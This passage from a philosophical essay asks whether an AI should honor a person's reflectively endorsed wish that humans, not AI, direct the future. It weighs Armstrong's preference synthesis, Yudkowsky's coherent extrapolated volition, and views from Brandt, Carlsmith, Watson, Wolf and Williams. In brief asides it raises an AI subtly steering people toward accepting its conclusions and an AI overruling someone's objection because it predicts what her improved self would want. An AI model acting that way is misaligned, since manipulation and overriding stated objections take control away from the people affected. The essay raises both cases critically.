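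Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them, but a higher level no longer wins automatically. A faint wish to satisfy some formal standard of conduct need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences are about the procedure itself, such as a philosopher's wish that her considered principles should count for more, and these can change how the AI combines preferences. The result is a utility function, a single scale on which the AI can compare outcomes. Armstrong wants one because he expects it to be stable, whereas a looser set of goals might drift in directions nobody chose.

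He isn't trying to find a perfectly harmonious set of values, or what Ana would want after ideal reflection. In the interview he says that a person with very simple preferences reaches harmony easily, and he worries that pushing people toward harmony would discard much of what they care about. If Ana remained torn between the patients and her wish, that would not be a problem for his procedure, though it might be for Frankfurt's.

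### "I did it my way"

In *Gratification: a useful concept, maybe new*, Armstrong uses "gratifications" to mean preferences about how something comes about rather than what comes about. He likes to win games with ingenious strategies of his own. He wants to understand mathematics himself even when he fully trusts that it is correct, and if his group finds a great solution to a problem, he would prefer that it be his. People give up some efficiency for gratifications, and are tempted to answer "I did it my way!" when someone questions such a preference.

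The wish for human authorship is largely a gratification on a huge scale. A commenter on the post objected that ordinary preferences about outcomes already cover these cases, since "I feel independent" and "others see me as independent" are outcomes too. Those two outcomes don't capture what Ana wants, because the forged history would produce both and she refuses it. Her wish could still count as a preference about outcomes if outcomes include the history behind them. Armstrong's utility function ranges over histories, so the AI can represent her wish whether or not we call it a preference about outcomes.

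It matters more whether the AI classifies the wish as an identity preference. Armstrong says that nearly all gratifications are identity preferences, because we value them as participants. He separates his wish to understand black holes, which is about his identity, from his wish that some human should understand them, which is about the world. Ana may never settle a border or plan a hospital herself. If she wants *humans* to do these things, her wish looks like a preference about the world, and the AI would add it to the others. If she wants to belong to a species that runs its own affairs, her wish looks more like an identity preference, and the AI would keep its satisfaction from falling too low. Armstrong would let the person's attitude to the trade-off decide which rule applies, but Ana may have no settled attitude.

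The wish also concerns what other people do. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong observes that many preferences are like this and counts it as an argument against just adding up everyone's preferences.

### False beliefs and ugly motives

In Armstrong's agenda, the AI corrects for a person's mistakes of fact. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI concludes that he wants happiness and respect, and steers him away from the relationship if it wouldn't bring them. The AI doesn't correct for bad motives, so a selfish or bigoted person gets a selfish or bigoted utility function, except where his own meta-preferences or other values oppose it.

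The difference arises because the AI can check a belief against the world. To reject a motive, it would need a standard, and Armstrong allows none except the person's own preferences. Moral realists, who think some things are right whatever anyone prefers, might supply another. He doesn't expect them to find a method that works, though he says he would defer to a compelling one.

If Ana wanted humans in charge because she thought they planned better, the AI would discard the wish or reduce it to a wish for good planning. She doesn't believe this, so under this scheme her pride gives the AI no reason to do either. But pride can include beliefs, such as the belief in human superiority that Turing teased. If Ana's pride included the belief that humans are the best thinkers, the AI should remove whatever part of her wish depended on it. She might then find another justification. Armstrong describes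 people who base a value on a false belief about souls, lose the belief, and then defend the same value as natural or traditional.

In the dating example, the AI looked past what the man asked for to what he hoped to get from it. If it treated Ana's wish the same way, it might wrongly conclude that she really wants her pride satisfied, and offer her monuments to human genius while it planned the century. In Armstrong's 2018 method, the AI tests whether someone wants to be slim or wants something he expects slimness to bring by considering how he would react to having either one without the other. Ana would refuse the monuments, just as she refuses the forged history, so the AI should leave her wish as it is.

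### When people reject the result

Suppose the AI finishes its work and tells Ana, "This is what you really prefer." Armstrong expects most people to answer "no!" to almost any result. In 2018 he called this attitude "You're not the boss of me!" and wasn't sure how serious it was. The AI might as well ignore the objection if people would object equally to any result. But if they'd object more to some results than to others, it could treat their resentment as one more thing to minimize.

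He later classified the refusal as a gratification. People who refuse usually have no better set of values in mind and simply dislike having values imposed on them. He thought they might accept nearly the same result from a humble AI that asked for their comments and let them adjust it. (He also mentioned that the AI might subtly steer them toward accepting it, which would spoil the point of asking.)

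For Ana this is the wish for human authorship again, applied to her own values. If an AI announced the correct weight of that wish, it would be doing to her what she doesn't want it to do to humanity. Armstrong's suggestion of a more considerate process helps only if her adjustments change the result. If the AI had planned for them and they made no difference, she would have something like a small forged history.

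### Ana's wish in numbers

An invented example shows how much the arithmetic affects the outcome. Suppose that Ana cares only about results and human authorship. The AI could direct the century, humans could direct it, or they could share direction, with people choosing the aims and settling the hardest disputes. Out of 100, AI direction scores 100 for results and 0 for authorship, shared direction scores 80 and 70, and human direction scores 60 and 100.

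Before Ana thinks about her pride, she weights results at 0.7 and authorship at 0.3, so shared direction scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 77. The first three rows of the table use weighted sums like this one, and the last row uses the lower of the two scores.

| Rule | AI directs | Shared direction | Humans direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.7 and 0.3, before she reflects | 70 | **77** | 72 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1, if she disowns the pride | **90** | 79 | 64 |
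| Weights 0.5 and 0.5, if she endorses it | 50 | 75 | **80** |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | **70** | 60 |

The effect of Ana's endorsement in the first three rows depends on how far it moves the weights. If *w* is the weight on authorship, the totals are 100 − 100*w* for AI direction, 80 − 10*w* for shared direction and 60 + 40*w* for human direction. AI direction scores highest when *w* is below about 0.22, human direction when it is above 0.4, and shared direction in between. If endorsing the pride raised Ana's weight only from 0.3 to 0.38, or disowning it lowered the weight only to 0.25, she would still get shared direction. Another woman whose weight fell from 0.6 to 0.45 when she disowned her pride would still get human direction.

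Under the rule in the last row, Ana gets shared direction whether she endorses her pride or disowns it, because the rule doesn't use the weights. Armstrong's remedy for such rules is to let endorsement move the point from which the AI measures a score. Suppose endorsement takes 20 points off every authorship score, so that Ana needs more human control to be equally satisfied. The lower score for each option then becomes −20, 50 and 60, and human direction ranks first. A shift of 5 points would have left shared direction ahead. Armstrong also wondered whether disowning an identity preference should be able to remove it, since it may be part of who we are even if we wish it weren't.

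His own rule is a smooth version of the lower score. It averages the two scores but gives more influence to the smaller. For scores *a* and *b*, with equal weights, the formula is

(*a*·e^(−*a*) + *b*·e^(−*b*)) / (e^(−*a*) + e^(−*b*)).

With scores out of 100, this rule is practically the same as taking the lower score, and shared direction beats human direction by 70 to 60. If we write the same scores as fractions of 1, human direction wins by 0.76 to 0.75. Only the units have changed, so a designer who uses this rule must also justify the choice of units.

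### Who chooses the weights?

Someone could fairly complain that the designer has decided Ana's case and is using her endorsement to hide that. The designer could have obtained any of the three arrangements by choosing different starting weights, a different adjustment or a different rule. Armstrong calls some of his own choices arbitrary. When a critic pointed out that many people have terrible meta-preferences, he replied that he would then give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may be sensible, but it relies on his judgment of their meta-preferences rather than their own.

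He can reply that everyone has to make such choices, since nobody can infer preferences from behavior without added assumptions. He also aims only for an adequate result, and expects many procedures to avoid disaster. This is a decent defense against the fear that the AI will do something monstrous, but it doesn't help with Ana's question, because none of the three arrangements is a disaster and they differ in the respect she cares about.

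Perhaps the rule should come from Ana's own meta-preferences, as the agenda partly allows, but the AI would then need another rule to combine those, which leads to the regress that troubled Frankfurt. He ended it with a person's lack of resistance to her motives. Armstrong ends it with a default procedure, written by the designer, for the highest level. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises doubts about both the designer and the person. It describes the scheme as mostly a list of hand-designed parts, where large models and computing power might do better, and warns that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out.

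A better reply is to measure the weights. Armstrong came to think the AI should copy how people actually trade off their preferences. If Ana understands the scores and picks human direction over shared direction, her weight on authorship must be above 0.4, assuming she adds the two considerations, whatever the designer thinks it should be.

This removes much of the arbitrariness, but it gives endorsement a smaller role. If the AI measures Ana's weights after her weeks of thought, her endorsement has already influenced them, and a bonus for endorsement would count it twice. If it measures them beforehand, it has to add a bonus, and the right size for that bonus can't be determined from her earlier choices. Measuring afterwards seems cleaner to me. The AI would then give Ana's wish the weight it has for her after she has thought about it, with no bonus for her endorsement.

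### Meta-preferences in later alignment work

By 2022 Armstrong was working on the related problem of what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, which he discusses in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). When physicists gave up the ether, for example, they had to carry over the results they had stated in terms of it. The concept of humans directing something could break down as well. If an AI drafts every option that a parliament considers and can predict which one will pass, it is unclear whether that arrangement should get an authorship score of 100 or 10, and somebody has to decide this before the weights can help.

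Most alignment work uses simpler methods than his. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that this method treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. If Ana marked down an AI's plan for a border out of pride, her rating would have the same effect whether she endorsed that pride or was ashamed of it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice to the economic theory of revealed preference. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82 percent treated preferences as a stand-in for values, according to *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and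 colleagues, 2024) calls the general approach "preferentist" and rejects it.

Armstrong's original question is still open, even for ordinary assistants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a student who keeps asking for direct answers when hints would teach her more, and raises the question of what a system should do about habits that people might not endorse on reflection. One approach is to have people reflect first, as in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), where the system holds a dialogue with each user to help her turn her values into preferences that an AI can use.

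But a person's general priorities may be a poor guide to her particular choices. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed data from 1,396 people who had reported how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. Features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual measures of the seven qualities. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11. Although rating chatbot answers is very different from choosing who will be in charge for a century, the finding is a reason not to infer Ana's weights from her statement that human authorship matters a great deal to her.

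The recent proposal closest to Armstrong's scheme is Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026). They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants to lasting values, that change as people interact with AI systems. They credit *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) with a layered picture of values too, but say it lacks a mechanism for training or control. In their proposal, the AI pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, but may use only policies that satisfy constraints they call meta-preferences. One requires that her layers of preference not conflict too much over time. Another requires that, looking back at the end, she not be too dissatisfied with how things went.

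If Ana's endorsement were treated as a limit, it could rule out letting the AI direct the century, however good the medicine was. But someone has to set how much conflict and regret the limits tolerate. A generous tolerance for regret could let the AI direct the century after all, while a strict one might require it to leave everything to humans. The limits are also the same for everyone, so these "meta-preferences" are the designers' views about how an AI may change people, and Ana may not share them.

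Kanwal and Tran also discuss a very cautious rule, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, that accepts a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every standard the person might come to have. They object that it would probably recommend inaction most of the time. In Ana's case, inaction means the AI withdraws and humans direct the century. Neither of the other arrangements matches human direction on authorship, so if caring only about authorship is one of the standards, the rule gives her what she wants whether or not she endorses that standard. It would also choose inaction for a neighbor who disowned his pride and wanted the AI to take over.

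## What people would endorse if they knew more and reflected longer

Ana learned that her wish comes from pride and spent weeks considering whether she minded, but she left a good deal out. For example, she didn't spend that time in hospitals with patients whose illnesses an AI-directed century would have prevented or cured. Armstrong would still take her values more or less as they stand, because he doesn't aim at what people would want after ideal reflection. Others think this gives too much importance to a few weeks of one person's life. They treat Ana's endorsement only as evidence of what she would endorse with more knowledge and time, and they think an AI should honor that idealized endorsement instead.

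Their best argument is that when Ana says she has thought it over and stands by her wish, she implies that she expects to go on standing by it, as in Frankfurt's comparison with checking a sum. Suppose the AI can tell that a month of hospital work would make her disown the wish. If it simply withdraws its offer, it acts on an approval that depends on her not having seen a hospital. A critic can fault that approval by Ana's own standard, because she took it to be one that would last.

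### Brandt's test

The philosopher Richard Brandt turned this thought into a test in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. He called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, including facts about its origin. Whoever presents the facts must not add praise or pressure. A man who grew up poor and hoards money in old age might find that his craving weakens if he repeatedly and clearly recalls that he is no longer poor, though recalling it once would probably change nothing.

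*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses an example to show why the exposure must be vivid. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. He isn't missing any information, but he would want to donate if he pictured those lives more vividly or saw the effect of saving them.

Ana has spent several weeks facing the fact that her wish comes from pride, so she has had some of the repetition. She knows what would be lost under human direction only in the way Denny knows about the malaria. She hasn't met people who will die of a disease that the AI would have ended ten years earlier, or lived beside a border that a human commission settled badly. She also doesn't know how many people would take part in running the century, or how AI direction would feel after fifty years, when the humiliation might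 have worn off. Some of what she hasn't faced could strengthen her wish, such as what it's like to grow up where other minds have already decided everything important.

A problem with Brandt's test is that Ana's wish passes if her pride took hold so early that no fact can change it. Passing shows only that the wish persists when she knows the facts, which doesn't mean the facts support it.

It also isn't obvious why informed desires should count for more than actual ones. David Enoch, as reported in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), draws an analogy with charging a watch's battery, which we have reason to do because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's desires make things good for her, informed desires have no independent answer to track. Sobel replies that informed desires are directed at the options as they really are. A woman who longs to marry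 her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she can't have. Similarly, an ice cream tester can clean people's palates between flavors so that they taste each one properly, without thinking that any flavor is the right answer.

Sobel's reply gives a good reason to show Ana what each century would be like. It explains less well why her pride should matter, because the origin of her wish is a fact about her, not about either century. Someone who learns that she loves pistachio because her grandmother did has learned nothing about how pistachio tastes. Sobel is also defending an account of a person's own well-being, and he allows that some of a person's informed desires may be unrelated to it. Ana's wish may be one of these desires, since she would accept worse medicine for herself.

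### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, set out the best-known plan for having an AI act on idealized endorsement. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humankind would want under better conditions, which he described in a series of clauses he called poetic. He wanted the AI to catch moral mistakes that nobody yet recognizes, as many people once failed to recognize that slavery was a crime.

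Under the first clause, the AI considers what we would want if we *knew more*. Fred decides on box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B. In Ana's case, the AI would remove any part of her wish that rests on mistakes about the two centuries.

The next condition is that we *thought faster*, which also covers thinking better. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler plan after another week of thought. With more time, Ana might also think of an arrangement that gives her most of the medicine and most of the authorship.

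The AI then considers what we would want if we *were more the people we wished we were*. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. The AI sees that this is a rationalization and that his real motive is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred, a hope that would deepen over the years. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred, with less of the hatred he wants to lose, would be horrified by his plan. Ana has no such wish about her pride. However, if she feels a faint unease about it that would grow over ten years into a wish to be rid of it, the AI should take that into account now.

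People also change one another, so Yudkowsky adds the condition that we *had grown up farther together*. He doesn't want the AI to work out what someone would become if she made her decisions alone in a padded cell. Under this condition, Ana would have spent years arguing with the patients' families and with people who share her wish.

Two clauses deal with disagreement. Under the first, the AI should act where its predictions of what we would want *converge rather than diverge*, and where humanity's course depends on decisions that people haven't yet made, it should keep the options open and wait. Under the second, it should act where people's wishes *cohere rather than interfere*. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than steering humanity toward one particular future,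 such as a century planned in detail by an AI, so people like Ana might be able to block such a plan even as a minority. But Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules in the same document. He worried that if people had to compromise on everything from the start, they could hardly ever agree to drop the rule of compromise.

The next clause, *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated*, matters most for endorsement. It means the AI should count only the desires and traits that a person would want it to count. Ana wants her wish counted even though it comes from pride, and programmers who thought pride was petty could not tell the AI to remove it from everyone. It is less clear whether Ana as she is today or a better-informed Ana decides what counts. Yudkowsky has the AI settle what to include early in the calculation, which favors Ana as she is today, but he words the condition as what she *would*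 want, which could mean an Ana who already knows more. Under the last clause, *interpreted as we wish that interpreted*, the procedure may rewrite itself or be replaced by something else.

### Seeing the motive and keeping the view

A simpler example comes from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment. A man wants the law to forbid green shoes and is convinced that he wants this out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. The example illustrates greater self-knowledge, which the article lists alongside knowing more facts and considering more arguments as a way to extrapolate what a person would want.

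This man loses a false belief about his own motive and drops the view that the motive supported, whereas Ana has lost the false belief and kept the view. On this one point, she already knows what a better-informed Ana would know, so a critic can no longer say that she would give up the wish if she knew where it came from. He has to name something else that would change her mind. He might say that she has only a sentence about her pride and not the whole printout. Perhaps she would feel differently if she watched her pride distort one judgment after another, and this is worth finding out. But if she has watched it and still isn't moved, he can't keep saying that she hasn't really taken the fact in, because then nothing she did could count as taking it in.

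Now imagine that the man reads the printout, admits that he is bitter, and wants the ban anyway. More self-knowledge won't change his mind, but the ban would still be unlikely because plenty of other people would go on wanting green shoes, not because he is bitter. Likewise, if the procedure refuses Ana, it may well be because other people want the medicine.

Yudkowsky agrees that between people, a refusal like Ana's is final. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protest. Human guesses about what others would want are unreliable, and we are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. He makes an exception for very powerful AI. A genie that explains why Fred's wish would kill him, and then grants it because he insists, has not helped him. But Fred doesn't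 grasp the danger in that story, whereas Ana already agrees with the AI about which century would be better.

### Keeping humankind in charge

Yudkowsky lists keeping humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny" among his motivations. He thinks one advantage of his proposal is that humanity never hands its destiny to an external god, however humane. Such a plan does not automatically protect Ana's wish, though she might expect it to.

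He intends the aim to follow from the procedure. As people become wiser, their actual decisions should come closer to what the AI predicts they would want, until they can vote directly. He stresses that this doesn't depend on a special rule added to the design. He also guesses that people would want the AI to give civilization emergency first aid and not "decide our futures for us", which is another prediction about what the procedure would produce. When a questioner worried that a majority of improved humans could override someone's rights, he declined to add a list of rights to the design because he thought he would get some of them wrong and that imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world.

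If improved human beings wanted an AI to run everything forever, the procedure would give them that. A fixed rule that humans must decide would protect Ana's wish better, but it would also bind future people who, after ample reflection, wanted something else. Yudkowsky could fairly add that whoever wrote the rule would be deciding humanity's future, which Ana doesn't want either.

Humans do have some control from the start. The programmers choose to begin with the wishes of everyone alive, and Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision. He also considers a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and answers only yes or no. In Arbital's version, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody learns what the AI would have done. The judge could prevent a disaster but might also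 reject a good future because it seems strange. Arbital's example is ancient Greeks who are horrified that their predicted future has no glorious deaths in battle. Ana might be an equally poor judge of a future in which nobody minded who was in charge.

Samantha Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's questioners, objected that the AI would be an "alien 'gift'" to fix what humanity couldn't, and suggested that humanity should improve itself instead. He replied that the AI would give people a breathing space in which to grow up. He added that the programmers and donors are human and intend to solve these problems, so he would call it humanity solving its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level". This may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but it offers Ana very little, because a few people would have chosen the procedure and everything after that would depend on what the AI predicts. The breathing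 space would suit her better if it really ended.

### Improved selves may disagree

Carlsmith doubts that there is only one improved Ana, as the argument has assumed so far. People have a mix of desires, habits and intuitions, not a settled list of goals that an AI could hold fixed while it gave them more information. What they come to value can depend on the order in which they learn things. Someone meets a partner who loves the Stoics, moves to another state and makes new friends, and ends up with different values than he would have had otherwise. The order could matter for Ana too, even though she would eventually have the same information either way. If she first spent a year in a children's hospital, she might see arguments about self-government as a luxury. If she first spent the year on a border commission that ended an old feud, she might read the hospital's records with sorrow and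 still keep her wish.

Connie Rosati has argued that a single improved self could not make the comparison. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article on full-information accounts of a person's good, she thinks that appreciating some lives requires already being a certain kind of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would have to be so changeable that she had no character left from which to prefer either. The same might be true of a life spent settling human affairs and a life spent enjoying a well-run century. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

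Perhaps Ana's own preferences could decide which way of improving her is the right one. Carlsmith points out that she may be as torn about this as about anything else, and that she could be wrong. It's no better to let the improved Ana choose, because almost any process can produce someone who approves of it. An AI that removed Ana's pride would create a woman who was glad it had, and an AI that left the pride in place would create one who was glad of that. He notes that even brainwashing could pass this test. (John Christman's test, which concerns the history of a desire, is one attempt to rule such cases out.)

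One reply is that the different paths may converge. Another, which Carlsmith also considers, is that they may not need to. Hardly any improved version of him would devote his life to eating bricks, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake even if those versions disagree about much else. Ana's choice is less clear, because sensible people disagree about it now and might still disagree after a thousand years of study. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests changing in small steps instead, with the person at each step approving the next. This would guard against sudden rewiring, but the two Anas above could each approve every step of her own year.

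Under the proposal, the AI shouldn't force an answer in cases like this. In Arbital's example, if nearly everyone would want not to be destroyed but people would still want different pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone. If improved versions of Ana disagreed about human authorship, the AI would likewise have no verdict to replace her present endorsement. But it could hardly leave the matter alone, because people share one future and can't each have their own arrangement for running it.

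### Why a stranger's verdict should count

Even if every improved Ana agreed, the present one could ask why she should obey them. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines. This version can't explain to the ordinary Carlsmith what the machines compute, but says it is "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have puppies playing in the grass. The improved one calls this a ridiculous mistake, and it isn't clear that there is any fact about which of them is right. An improved Ana might similarly say that she no longer sees any difference between a human decision and an AI's.

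Norlin reports a related objection from Rosati, that a person may not care what her ideal adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. Norlin thinks that whether real people would care is an empirical question, and he points to a milder standard on which the adviser knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing. By this standard the improved Ana is roughly Ana after several excellent years of study, and it would be strange if Ana had no interest in what that woman thought. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, discusses another of Rosati's worries, that such accounts identify a person with her present motives and so can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. He replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. Ana's ideal of belonging to a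 species that runs its own affairs should then be among the motives she brings to the process.

Carlsmith concludes, "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." He would treat improved selves as advisers, trust them less as they become harder to understand, and accept that he has to choose. This seems right about Ana's own deliberation, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do, since the AI has to either act or hold back, regardless of what Ana thinks of its reasons. Yudkowsky similarly says that his procedure would have no moral authority and that nobody would be obliged to change her mind to agree with it. He defends it instead as a way of helping people. That defense is weaker the less Ana could recognize the result as help, and she has already said what sort of help she doesn't want.

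### When an AI works out the verdict

Another difficulty is that Ana may not get what she wants under this proposal. She wants human beings to decide the future, but an AI would calculate what they would decide and then act on it. A man who wants better health doesn't face this difficulty, because he loses nothing if an AI works out what he would choose on reflection.

Ana wants people to choose, and predicting what they would choose is not the same as their choosing it. A defender can say that people would still be deciding, because the AI's actions would depend on what they would have wanted, much as a lawyer's conduct depends on her client's instructions. But the client has given instructions, whereas here nobody has argued the matter through and reached a decision. If that argument took place at all, it was only as part of a calculation.

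Yudkowsky anticipated something close to this. If the AI predicts that people wouldn't want a mere machine to predict them, he expects the attempt to end early and harmlessly. Suppose Ana objects to being predicted. The AI must make at least one prediction about her to learn this, but that is a small intrusion, like asking someone whether she minds being asked. It would be worse for her if she said she minded and the AI went ahead because it calculated that an improved Ana wouldn't. Her objection to being overruled this way would then have failed because of a calculation she never agreed to.

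She could escape this if the AI used its knowledge to inform her instead. It could take her to the hospital and the border, show her the printout of her emotions, tell her which facts it expects to change her mind, and let her do the thinking. She would take in far less than a superintelligence could, and patients would die while she thought. The AI could also strongly influence her conclusion by choosing which facts she sees and in what order. Still, the decision would be hers rather than a forecast of what she would decide. If she kept her wish after a year of this, a critic who still appealed to an improved Ana would have to rely on facts the real Ana can't grasp, and it is in grasping those facts that the improved Ana is most like a stranger to her.

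## The view that good reasons matter and endorsement does not

Suppose Ana still has her wish after her year in the hospital and on the border commission. Some philosophers would say that an AI should honor it if human authorship is worth wanting. If it isn't, they think her approval adds little, however well informed she is. A man who collects old bus timetables may completely approve of his hobby after years of thought. His friends might help him for his sake, but his approval doesn't make the timetables any more interesting.

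### Wanting and valuing

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) distinguishes wanting something from valuing it, which means thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees nothing good in doing this, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh. More often, people see some good in what they want, but want it more strongly than they value it.

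Two people can want the same thing although only one of them values it, so it matters why Ana wants human authorship. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. He warns that some desires color our judgment while they last. If Ana thinks human authorship is precious only in the hour after someone calls people obsolete, she wants it without valuing it. Upbringing can have a similar effect. Someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong may shrink from it and even call it wicked, though he sees nothing to justify staying married. People might likewise say out of habit that humans must be masters of their fate.

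Watson also thinks that Frankfurt has the order of deliberation wrong. People usually begin by asking what is most worth doing, not which of their desires should move them. Whatever counts in favor of an action also gives them a reason to want to be moved by the desire to do it. If this is right, Ana's endorsement adds nothing to the case for human authorship beyond whatever reasons she has for it, and an AI could consider those directly.

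A defender might answer that frustrating Ana's wish would hurt her, which is a reason to honor it whatever its merits. Watson agrees that a frustrated desire gives a person some reason to act, but he points out that it is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower may do that as well as satisfying it would. If the humiliation of letting the AI plan the century were the only reason to honor Ana's wish, the AI could plan the century while a therapist helped her lose the wish.

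Pride could, however, be part of what makes running our own affairs valuable. Watson observes that we value some activities only because we have appetites for them. A creature that never got hungry could understand eating as nourishment but would miss most of what we enjoy about dinner. We still think those pleasures are real, and that someone who lost all hunger and lived on tasteless capsules would have lost something worth having. Ana could say the same about pride. Perhaps a creature without it would see no point in running its own affairs, and perhaps people who lost it would be worse off. But she would then have to judge that pride itself is worth having, which is a stronger claim than that she doesn't mind it.

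### Being able to see good reasons

In Watson's account, a person's values are what she judges to be good, and she may judge badly. The philosopher Susan Wolf illustrated this problem in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) with the case of JoJo, the favorite son of a brutal dictator. JoJo spends his childhood at his father's side, takes over the country, and has people jailed and tortured on a whim. He does what he wants without being forced, and on reflection he is the sort of man he wants to be. He meets both Frankfurt's conditions and Watson's. Wolf still doubts that he is responsible for what he does, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. She requires a responsible person to be sane, by which she means able to recognize and appreciate the world for what it is, including what is right and wrong in it.

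Wolf was writing about blame, not about what an AI should honor. But JoJo is still a problem for step 4 of the argument for Ana's wish, because an AI that honored whatever people reflectively endorse would help him run his prisons. One could reply that the prisoners' rights forbid this and that endorsement itself is not at fault. That reply doesn't cover a servant who grew up believing that his own comfort counts for nothing and who, on reflection, is glad to live that way. An AI that looked after him would serve him badly if it simply accepted his endorsement.

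Wolf requires only an ability, so Ana can meet the requirement without being right about human authorship. She does much better than JoJo because she knows what the patients stand to lose and counts it as a loss. Pride may still have damaged her judgment on one subject. If every argument for the AI's plan sounds to her like an insult, she can't judge a good one fairly, and we can learn little from her weeks of thought about how strong the arguments were.

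The value of the wish matters even more on the view Wolf defends in an earlier paper, *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980). She argues that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons deserves credit even if they couldn't have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong deserves blame only if they could have. So if human authorship is worth wanting, and Ana wants it for the right reasons, it hardly matters that she couldn't have wanted anything else.

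### What Ana could say for her wish

Ana can't say that the AI is dangerous or that people would do a better job, because she believes neither. She might borrow some reasons from Yudkowsky, who wrote a series of essays about what would make a future good to live in after proposing a plan for extrapolating humanity's wishes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) begins with the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. He had thought this absurd, since no engineer feels bound by past designs, but changed his mind when he learned that the law is supposed to be predictable so that people can plan their lives around it. He thinks something similar about powerful AI, which would leave people room to steer their own lives if it improved the general rules they live under, but not if it arranged each life for the best result.

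This reason counts against some parts of the AI's offer more than others. If the AI ends a disease, people are as free to run their lives as before, and those who would have been ill are much freer. If it settles every border and decides what to build and where, people have less left to decide. An AI that knew this reason could keep the medicine in its offer and withdraw most of the rest, while one that knew only that Ana endorses her wish would have to keep or withdraw the whole offer.

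*Amputation of Destiny* (2008) is about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live long, safe and entertaining lives while vastly intelligent machines called Minds run their civilization. Yudkowsky objects that the humans are not the main characters. He favors building a powerful AI that isn't a person, so that we don't live alongside greater characters. This would comfort someone who minds being outranked, but it doesn't help Ana, who would be no happier if something with no inner life planned the century.

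A critic will say that wanting to be a main character is just pride again, and may be partly right, but what a main character does also has consequences. People in the Culture can climb mountains and win tournaments, but very little depends on whether they do. We'd think something was missing from the life of a capable adult whose family arranged everything for her, even if they did it very well and nobody else knew.

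This thought is harder to extend from one person to humankind. If humans direct the century, Ana will have one vote among billions and will probably never change the outcome. Her life might contain as many consequential choices under AI direction as under human direction, or more if better medicine gives her thirty extra years. So the value of steering one's own life supports her wish only weakly. To defend the wish, she needs a reason to care that *we* decide, even when her own part is tiny.

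### Loyalty that needs no cosmic warrant

Bernard Williams offers such a reason in *The Human Prejudice*. He begins by denying that the universe has a point of view from which human beings either matter or fail to matter. He thinks people who find human life absurd because the universe is so large are confusing failing a test of cosmic significance with there being no such test. Human beings matter more to us than other creatures do, and we can act on that without claiming that they are more important in absolute terms.

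Critics call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves made false and self-serving claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "It's a human being" seems to be a reason on its own. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like. Williams admits that the attitude could still be a prejudice despite this difference. But critics who want to base our concern on self-awareness or rationality instead have to explain why those traits matter. They can say that we value these traits, but we also value human beings. If they say that it is simply better for the world to contain rational creatures, they are relying on the cosmic point of view again.

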